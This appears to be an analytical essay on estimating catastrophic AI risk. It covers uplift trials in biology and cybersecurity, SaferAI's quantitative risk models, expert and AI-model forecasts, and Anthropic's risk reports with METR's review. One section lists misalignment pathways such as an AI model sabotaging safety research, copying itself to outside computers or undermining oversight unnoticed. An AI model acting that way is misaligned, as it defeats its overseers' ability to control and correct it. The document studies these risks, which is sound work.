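People in the control group can also cheat by using AI. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 30%, but a quarter of the control group use it. The control group's success rate would be 15%, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 points to 15. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

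Neither of Active Site's groups could email anyone or post questions on forums. This made the comparison cleaner but less realistic, because a real attacker could ask people for help under some pretext. If helpful strangers can give much the same advice as a chatbot, the trial overstates what AI adds.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

People with some training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. They may also be more likely to attempt an attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. But there are far more novices than people with some training.

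AI can add as much risk by helping many novices as by helping one expert. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers are novices and one is an expert. AI raises each novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02% and the expert's from 10% to 20%. This adds 0.1 expected successful attacks from the novices combined and another 0.1 from the expert. A trial with 200 experts in each group would have a good chance of detecting the experts' improvement. But a trial of 153 novices would almost certainly record no successes, and readers might wrongly conclude that helping novices adds no risk.

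The limited evidence from cybersecurity suggests that AI helps novices more than trained people. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest simulated attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained people. But most of the estimates for whole attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. The trained people may also have had less room to improve on an easy task.

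Trials of experts in biology would be harder to run than trials of novices. A METR researcher who helped run Active Site's trial points out that experts are harder to recruit. Success is also harder to define when a team is doing new research than when a student is following an established method, and dual-use research needs closer oversight. The researcher still thinks that work on such trials should begin now.

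### How quickly the results go out of date

Companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of Active Site's trial. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by that November Rodriguez and colleagues had reported that newer models gave better advice. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The later cybersecurity trial also used 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The UK institute has since found models that can break into its hardest simulated network without human help. A null result from 2025 is therefore poor evidence about the models of December 2026.

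The METR researcher accepts that companies cannot run a trial for every release, since they often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The researcher proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can apply to every model. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then building cheap automated tests around those points.

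This schedule makes sense only if a company can reverse its decision. It can tighten the safeguards on a chatbot if a trial later reveals a danger, but it can't recall open weights. The METR researcher adds that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because good ones take months to develop.

The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. It cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for leading biology benchmarks, so money is apparently not the main obstacle to running controlled trials.

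A trial may also understate what AI can do at the time. In Active Site's AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better than students paid by the hour. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This doesn't rule out a benefit from heavier use, because the organisers did not randomise how much people used AI, and those who were struggling may have turned to it more often.

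### From laboratory success to an outbreak

Completing a laboratory task is not itself a harm, so estimating harm from uplift requires a further step. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to make that estimate. The harm event was a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage.

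Before the results came out, the median forecast for Active Site's trial was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts, at 30% and 40%, were the furthest from the results. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. This hypothetical fivefold uplift in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the median forecast of the risk of an outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

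The steps an attacker must complete beyond laboratory work, such as obtaining materials and releasing the virus, make an outbreak less likely, but they don't by themselves explain why the second ratio is smaller. If an attacker who succeeds in the laboratory has a 1% chance of completing everything else, then raising laboratory success from 5% to 25% raises overall success from 0.05% to 0.25%, which is still a fivefold increase.

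The ratio shrinks if some of the risk does not depend on novices' skills at all. Accidents at professional laboratories would count as human-caused outbreaks, and so would attacks by governments or by trained scientists. Suppose that these account for 0.2 of the 0.3 percentage points, and that only the remaining 0.1 rises in proportion to novices' success:

Risk with a fivefold uplift = 0.2% + (5 × 0.1%) = 0.7%

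This matches the median forecast. The same calculation gives 1.2% for a tenfold uplift, and the forecasters gave 1.3% when told to assume that half of the participants succeeded. The fit doesn't prove that they reasoned this way, because other considerations could produce similar numbers. Active Site removed the models' safety filters, for instance, so forecasters may have expected the public versions to give attackers less help. They may also have expected governments to respond to an alarming result.

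The extra 0.4 points reflect more than novices' new skills. In a world where AI helps students this much, it probably also helps trained scientists, both to cause outbreaks and to stop them. The forecasters estimated the absolute risk in such a world, not the marginal risk from one model.

They did not expect uplift on this scale soon. After seeing the results, they gave a median forecast for the AI group of 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis, and the forecasts may well prove too low if wrong advice was one of the main obstacles.

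The link between uplift and outbreaks is much less certain than the trial's results. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts for an outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and this uncertainty carries over into risk models that combine many such estimates. If the simple sum above is roughly right, doubling novices' success would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.4%, an increase of a third, but a trial the size of Active Site's would probably not detect such a doubling.

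## Calculating expected harm with a risk model

A controlled trial can measure how much AI helps with one part of an attack. To estimate the harm, an analyst also needs figures for the other parts, the number of people who try, and the damage each successful attack does. A risk model combines these figures. Engineers call the general approach probabilistic risk assessment. They break the path to a harm into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates while tracking their uncertainty.

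### How nuclear regulators came to use numbers

American nuclear regulators once argued that even the worst reactor accident would have almost no consequences, because physical barriers would contain the radioactive material. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue instead that severe accidents were unlikely enough, which required numbers. The research organisation SaferAI uses this history in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* to argue that AI regulators should make the same change.

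*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and follows what happens next, depending on which safety systems work.

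Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and a backup fails one time in ten. Multiplying these gives one meltdown in a million years. But if the same power cut can disable both cooling systems, the backup will tend to fail when the emergency cooling does, and the true figure could be as high as one in 100,000 years.

The study drew intense criticism, and the commission rejected part of it in 1979. But the analysts had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such faults. Regulators later set a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

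SaferAI hopes that rough numbers for AI will similarly give critics something definite to correct. The comparison with reactors is limited, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system, which people use for almost anything.

### The six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., December 2025) sets out SaferAI's method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

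Each **scenario** combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The researchers' lists allow 560 combinations, so they kept only the nine that were plausible, common in the past and likely to change with AI. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments.

**Break each scenario into quantities.** The basic formula is:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

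The researchers then divide the chance of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but each division can leave out a route that an expert would have considered when answering a broader question.

The researchers first estimate a baseline value for every quantity, assuming attackers get no real help from language models. They use historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and an outside expert reviews the result. Much of the data comes from the two or three years before the study, when language models existed but, the researchers argue, gave attackers little benefit.

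The baseline is uncertain because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the yearly total at about $500 billion, with a confidence interval wide enough to include double that amount.

The researchers tie each quantity to a benchmark, using test scores as indirect evidence because nobody can observe how often attackers succeed with an AI model that has just come out. Uplift trials would be more informative, but they are expensive and quickly go out of date. From more than 20 candidates, the researchers chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Neither tests how well an AI model can deceive people, although several scenarios depend on deception.

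**Experts estimate uplift.** They suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, then estimate how likely attackers with that model would be to succeed at a given stage. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They then discuss their reasons and answer again, but they don't have to agree.

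To combine the estimates, the researchers arrange the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those it influences. The probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities with arrows leading to it. For example, an arrow runs from the benchmark score to the chance of success at a stage, so entering a better score changes that chance and the total expected harm.

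They then use Monte Carlo simulation to see how uncertain the total is. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from an expert's range, calculates the expected harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty. All the values in each run come from the same expert, so that one person's optimistic guesses do not mix with another's pessimistic ones.

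### Three false numbers

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They took a scenario with 12 probabilities, falsified three of them, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave it to a cybersecurity expert. They told him that the scenario might contain false values, but not how many or which.

| Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|
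| 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| 70% | 90% | A little high |
| 90% | 25% | This stage would not be a significant obstacle |

He objected to all three, and each time his view was closer to the original. The researchers conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was only one reviewer, he knew to look for errors, and the researchers published his comments on only the three false values. If he accepted the other nine, the result is impressive, because someone picking three of the 12 at random would have only a 1 in 220 chance of choosing all three false values. If he also called several of the genuine estimates too high or too low, the result means much less. Recognising an exaggerated number is also easier than knowing the true one, and his 60% differed from the original 50%.

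### A small example

The figures in this example are invented. Before AI, 200 criminals each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 in damage.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
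| Expected yearly harm | $100 million | $360 million | 3.6 |

No single quantity rises by more than 60%, but expected harm more than triples because the increases multiply. A company that measured only AI's effect on the success rate would find a 50% increase and miss most of the change.

The next table keeps the other three quantities at their values with AI and varies only the chance of success.

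| Chance of success with AI | Expected yearly harm | Change from $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $96 million | 4% lower |
| 2% | $240 million | 2.4 times |
| 3% | $360 million | 3.6 times |
| 6% | $720 million | 7.2 times |

In the top row, AI reduces the harm slightly even though there are more attackers and each tries more often. This could happen if defenders used AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. Murray and colleagues leave such improvements out of their risk models, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards, and both choices raise their estimates.

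### What the cybersecurity study found

Human experts supplied uplift estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine accepted. Each had to produce and then revise 50 sets of figures, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. According to SaferAI, this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

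In seven of the nine scenarios, AI from late 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts treated AI as already good at researching victims and writing personalised emails. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide each change among the four quantities, working with logarithms because the quantities multiply. In the invented example, this method would assign 37% of the increase to the number of attempts per attacker, 32% to the success rate, 17% to the number of attackers and 14% to the damage. In the real study, no quantity dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because the simulated experts expected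 that more attempts would increase the risk of arrest.

The estimated harm fell in two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers found that part of the fall came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is at least $0.1 million, most likely $1 million and at most $20 million. For quantities like this, the researchers calculate the average as:

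(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

This gives about $4 million. A simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely figure to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million. The average drops to about $1.2 million, even though the expert believes that AI makes a typical attack worse. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI reduces harm.

Human and simulated experts both estimated one of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When these estimates are multiplied together, the humans' estimated increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the study's harm estimates for them are far lower than human experts would have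 given.

But the humans may have been wrong. One gave a value with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less harm from an AI model that could solve a harder task, although by assumption it could also solve the easier ones.

The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The numbers are also out of date. The "late 2025" results are for AI that could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and AI models have become much better at hacking since then.

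Experts also predicted large increases in a more direct survey, Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025), which covered malicious programs that spread by themselves. If the relevant AI capability were widely available, the experts' median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple, and expected yearly damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This sample was also small.

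### Dependent steps and missing scenarios

Jackson and colleagues based their list of open problems on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and three other SaferAI researchers co-wrote the paper, so some of the strongest objections to these risk models come from people who build them.

One objection is that most risk models treat their quantities as independent. An AI model that is good at one stage of an attack will probably be good at others, and a higher success rate should attract more attackers. Suppose AI is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, there are 200 attackers and 2% of attempts succeed. If it is strong, there are 400 attackers and 6% succeed. If each attacker makes 50 attempts a year and each success causes $500,000 of damage, the yearly harm is either $100 million or $600 million, and the average is $350 million.

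A risk model that draws the two quantities independently will sometimes combine 400 attackers with a 2% success rate, or 200 with 6%. Its average harm of $300 million is close to the true average, but it puts the chance of the $600 million outcome at 25% when it is really 50%. The error is therefore much larger for the probability of a large harm than for the average.

The SaferAI method already accounts for some of the dependence between its estimates. The experts estimate each stage on the assumption that the attacker has completed the previous one, and a shared benchmark score makes several probabilities rise together. Modelling every connection would be difficult because someone would have to estimate how closely each pair of quantities is related, and ten quantities form 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues warn that bad estimates of these relationships could do more harm than leaving them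 out. The best compromise is probably to include only the few connections that could change the conclusion, such as the one between profits and the number of attackers.

Missing scenarios are harder to deal with. Nine scenarios cannot cover all cybercrime, and SaferAI's selection favours attacks that were already common. Some of the workshop's participants therefore thought many current estimates were lower bounds. If the modelled scenarios add up to $700 million a year, a regulator cannot conclude that total harm is below a limit of $1 billion. If they add up to $1.2 billion, the regulator can conclude that total harm is above the limit, provided that the estimates are right and the scenarios do not overlap.

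Murray and colleagues reply that entirely new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, the period their method covers. This is reasonable for ordinary fraud but less convincing for catastrophes, where the worst outcome may well come from something that has never happened.

### Scarce experts and false precision

Few people understand both AI and the field in which it might do harm. The workshop considered two substitutes for such experts: superforecasters and language models. Superforecasters are good at estimating probabilities, but it is unclear whether they can judge how a particular AI ability would help at one stage of a cyberattack. Language models are inexpensive and can run continuously, but using them to estimate the dangers of language models is somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues suggest using them with human oversight and checking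 their estimates against known answers.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suggested it would be simpler to describe the new AI model to the experts and ask how much yearly damage they expect. The experts could then allow for everything they consider important, including better defences and government intervention. The commenter also objected to SaferAI's argument that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree on the details but not on the total, the commenter argued, they must disagree with how the risk model combines the details, and the calculation hides that disagreement.

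The SaferAI researchers replied that experts who answer a broad question may be imagining different scenarios. Estimating each part separately also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. They cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates, but accepted that it might not apply here. They would like to ask both kinds of question and use the answers to the broad one to correct the risk model. This seems right, since a large gap between the two answers would reveal either a missing consideration or a careless guess.

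Detailed risk models can look scientific and give falsely precise results even when their inputs are guesses. Small errors in the inputs also multiply. If an attack has five stages and each has a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. An expert who puts each stage at 60% will get 7.8%, about two and a half times the correct figure. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't remove the false precision, because it shows the experts' uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance that the risk model itself is wrong.

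The results are also easy to misread. Murray and colleagues want to be able to say, for example, that they are 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. The 90% is their confidence in a claim about average damage, not the probability that damage in a given year will exceed $1 billion (an exceedance probability). Suppose everyone knew that an attack had a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage and otherwise caused none. They could be certain that the expected damage was $1 billion a year, yet the probability of at least $1 billion of damage in any one year would be only 1%. The researchers acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with heavy tails and recommend modelling rare, extreme losses separately.

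Jackson and colleagues' main remedy is to build several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If two risk models give different damage estimates but rank the same safeguard first, a government can reasonably choose that safeguard. The government would need much better evidence to declare an AI model safe because its estimated harm was just below a limit.

Researchers can test parts of a risk model for a catastrophe that has not happened, though they can't fully check it. For example, they can predict the result of an uplift trial before running it. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that when AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group of a certain type will attack substantially more often. Security companies should be able to see an increase that large. If they don't, something in the model is wrong, although other changes in crime and defence could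 make the result hard to interpret.

### Loss of control has no ordinary baseline

Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but they say marginal risk works somewhat differently for loss of control because there is no "baseline". They do not explain why there is none, but it is probably because people cannot lose control of an AI system unless one exists. For misuse, analysts can count the attacks criminals made on companies before language models existed and ask how many more there will be with AI.

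The risk without AI is therefore zero by definition, so the marginal risk of having AI at all equals the absolute risk. An analyst could still use the company's previous AI model as the baseline.

The absence of past cases also makes the other steps harder. There are no historical rates for estimating how often an AI system would try to escape oversight or how often it would succeed. Jackson and colleagues note that there is also no shared catalogue of the stages like the one for cyberattacks. SaferAI's researchers have since said they are taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

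### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic also describes this kind of risk in words. Its 2026 Risk Reports first rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI models as "very low" and then, in August, as "low". The change suggests that the risk has grown, but readers can't tell by how much. It could have risen from 0.01% to 0.02%, or from 0.1% to 3%.

The August report is structured much like a risk model. In it, Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as an AI model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. For each type of misalignment, the report considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it could do, and how likely the harm is to escape mitigation. It rates most of these factors in words.

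Verbal ratings of probability cannot be multiplied until someone assigns them numbers, and readers may assign very different ones. For severe misalignment that is present in most situations but still undiscovered, Anthropic rates the likelihood as very low and the chance that mitigation fails as somewhat low. One reader might take these to mean 0.01% and 10%, which gives 0.001%. Another might take them to mean 1% and 40%, which gives 0.4%. Both could agree with Anthropic's assessment even though their estimates differ by a factor of 400.

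Both ratings also depend on Anthropic's central claim that its AI models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic uses this claim to treat the lack of evidence for severe misalignment as a sign that there is none, and to argue that it would catch harmful behaviour in time. If the claim is false, both ratings are too low.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the AI models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public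 version.

The reason for a low rating matters because capabilities are improving quickly. Suppose two assessors each put the risk from an AI model at 0.05% (an invented figure), but for different reasons.

| | Assessor who trusts the training and safeguards | Assessor who relies on limited capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI model is misaligned | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that it could cause a catastrophe if misaligned | 50% | 0.5% |
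| Chance that safeguards fail | 10% | 50% |
| Risk | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk if the next AI model's capability figure is 50% | 0.05% | 5% |

Both assessors could honestly call the present risk low, but the second expects it to rise a hundredfold with the next AI model. Even rough ranges for each factor would reveal this disagreement before the company built that model.

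## Forecasting catastrophes that have never happened

A risk model builds its estimate from parts, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. Forecasting projects usually ask people, and more recently AI models, for the whole probability at once. Asking this way works well for elections, because forecasters can learn from hundreds of earlier ones and the result arrives on a known date. No AI system has killed a tenth of humanity, so forecasters have no base rate for such a catastrophe, and most questions about one will stay open for decades.

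### Writing the question

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The question would resolve as extinction even if 4,000 people survived on an island and later repopulated the Earth. According to *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), AI counted as the cause if the event would have been extremely unlikely "but for" AI's substantial involvement within the previous year. AI would probably count as the cause if terrorists released a virus six months after designing it with a chatbot, but might not if they had kept the virus in a freezer for two years.

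McCaslin and colleagues describe how they write criteria for events nobody has seen. They draft several versions of a question and look for cases in which each would give the wrong answer. They check whether anyone could settle the question in practice, and how much a forecaster would have to read to understand it. They also adjust thresholds so that neither answer is nearly certain, since people learn little from a question whose answer they already know.

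One of their questions is about AI systems taking away people's basic freedoms. It resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. An automated quarantine system in a pandemic could meet the second condition without any AI seizing power. The writers could exclude that case by asking who made the decision, but the answer would be harder to check.

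Some criteria rely on a named judge. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Anyone can check what Bostrom has said, but forecasters must predict his standards as well as how the technology will develop.

Under the LEAP panel's question, a global catastrophe has happened if more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period have died by its end. About 170,000 people die every day, which is some 310 million in five years, or nearly 4% of humanity. Read literally, the version of the question that covers every cause would therefore require only about 500 million extra deaths, not 800 million.

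### What short-term accuracy shows

Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve quickly. Most superforecasters got the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They continued to do well for several years, but the questions were about geopolitics.

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated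 progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about every technology.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Such a record is poor evidence of an ability to judge catastrophes, since someone who always predicts no change will be right about extinction until it happens.

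The institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their forecasts of risk by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

A surprise about AI's abilities may not settle an argument about its dangers. In a hypothetical case, two forecasters each give a 20% chance of superhuman AI by 2050. One thinks such an AI would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 30%, so their overall forecasts of catastrophe are 0.2% and 6%. After the Olympiad result, both raise the chance of superhuman AI to 80%, which raises their overall forecasts to 0.8% and 24%. The forecasts are still 30 times apart because they learned nothing from the result about what such an AI would do.

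*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to the forecasters who do best. But it acknowledges that extending this method to distant questions is an open problem.

### Slow and rapid AI progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. They answered separately for the same slow and rapid scenarios as in the cybercrime forecasts. Their threshold is much higher than the Delphi study's, which a financial loss alone could reach. The median forecasts were:

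| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute writes that moving from the slow world to the rapid one implies a fivefold increase in risk. The forecasts show how worried experts would be if they learned that progress had been rapid. Learning this would also give them evidence about the kind of world they were in, so the forecasts do not establish that slowing AI down would remove four fifths of the danger.

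Suppose that an arms race between great powers makes rapid progress more likely and separately makes catastrophe more likely, because rival governments neglect safety. Suppose also that the speed of progress itself doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe. The table shows 2,000 equally likely futures, half of them with an arms race.

| | Rapid progress | Catastrophes among these | Slow progress | Catastrophes among these |
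|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 900 | 99 | 100 | 11 |
| No arms race | 100 | 1 | 900 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 20 (2%) |

These totals exactly match LEAP's forecasts for 2100, but the risk is 11% with an arms race and 1% without one, however fast AI progresses. A treaty that slowed AI but left the arms race in place would therefore prevent no catastrophes.

A common cause can also hide an effect. If better ways of controlling AI made companies willing to move faster, rapid progress would be more common in the safer futures, and the gap between the forecasts would understate the danger of rapid progress.

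Some of LEAP's gap is probably causal. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. To isolate that effect, the institute could ask about a slowdown with an unrelated cause, such as an earthquake that stopped advanced chip production for two years. This would not isolate the effect completely, because the earthquake could also cause a recession.

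### AI's share of all catastrophes

LEAP's experts also forecast catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, their median forecast was a 15% chance by 2100, compared with 10% for AI-related catastrophes. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each expert separately. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

The total is a useful baseline for judging how much AI matters compared with nuclear war, natural pandemics and everything else. As with the similar subtraction for AIRO, the remaining 5% is not necessarily the risk in a world without AI, because AI also changes the other dangers. It might speed up vaccines and so prevent a pandemic, or it might make a nuclear government fear for its missiles and fire first. Two sets of invented figures fit LEAP's forecasts equally well:

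| Risk by 2100 | AI reduces other dangers | AI adds to other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Other catastrophes in a world without AI | 8% | 3% |
| Other catastrophes with rapid AI progress | 5% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophes with rapid AI progress | 10% | 10% |
| Total with rapid AI progress | 15% | 15% |
| Marginal risk from AI | 7 points | 12 points |

The experts disagreed about whether the causes can be separated. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial on their own. Two experts who expect the same nuclear war, in which AI gave the generals bad advice, may disagree about whether to count it as AI-related.

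The slow-progress forecasts are weak evidence about the net effect of faster AI on other dangers. An expert who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% and AI's share of the total risk at 30% would have a total of about 6.7%. That leaves 4.7% for other causes, close to the 5% left under rapid progress. The typical expert may therefore expect faster AI to have little effect on these dangers, or expect its good and bad effects to roughly cancel out. The evidence is weak because medians from different questions may come from different experts.

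### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The published figure is the median.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares the forecasts of LEAP's experts with those of AI models. At the launch in September 2026 there were four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

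| A tenth of humanity dies | AI-caused, AIRO | AI-caused, LEAP | Any cause, AIRO | Any cause, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

In the models' forecasts, the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is 0.01% for the first year and about 0.46% for the remaining three years and a few months to the end of 2030. The average chance per year is roughly 14 times as high in the later period.

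The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, and since neither of those can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. So three models gave between 4.5% and 7.5%, and Opus 5's forecast was at most a third of any of theirs. A user who sees only the median would not know that one of the best available models gave a much lower forecast.

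Agreement among the other three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts would be, because the models come from two companies, were probably trained on much of the same text, and can find the same published forecasts online, perhaps including LEAP's.

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. This is a good reason to take AI forecasts seriously, but for AI models, as for superforecasters, a record on resolved questions is only indirect evidence of how accurate their forecasts about 2050 are.

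AIRO's main advantage is that the models can answer hundreds of related questions without fatigue. For example, the institute asks each model to assume that AI advances faster over the next six months than the model forecast, with the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index reaching the model's own 75th percentile. The forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 then rises from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. Like LEAP's two scenarios, this comparison does not measure the causal effect of faster progress.

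### Deaths that would happen anyway

LEAP and AIRO count the people an AI catastrophe might kill, but not the people AI might save. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that this omission makes not building superintelligence look safer than it is. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people will go on dying every day, mostly of disease and ageing. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

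His simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

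This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch raised the years people had left from 40 to only 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

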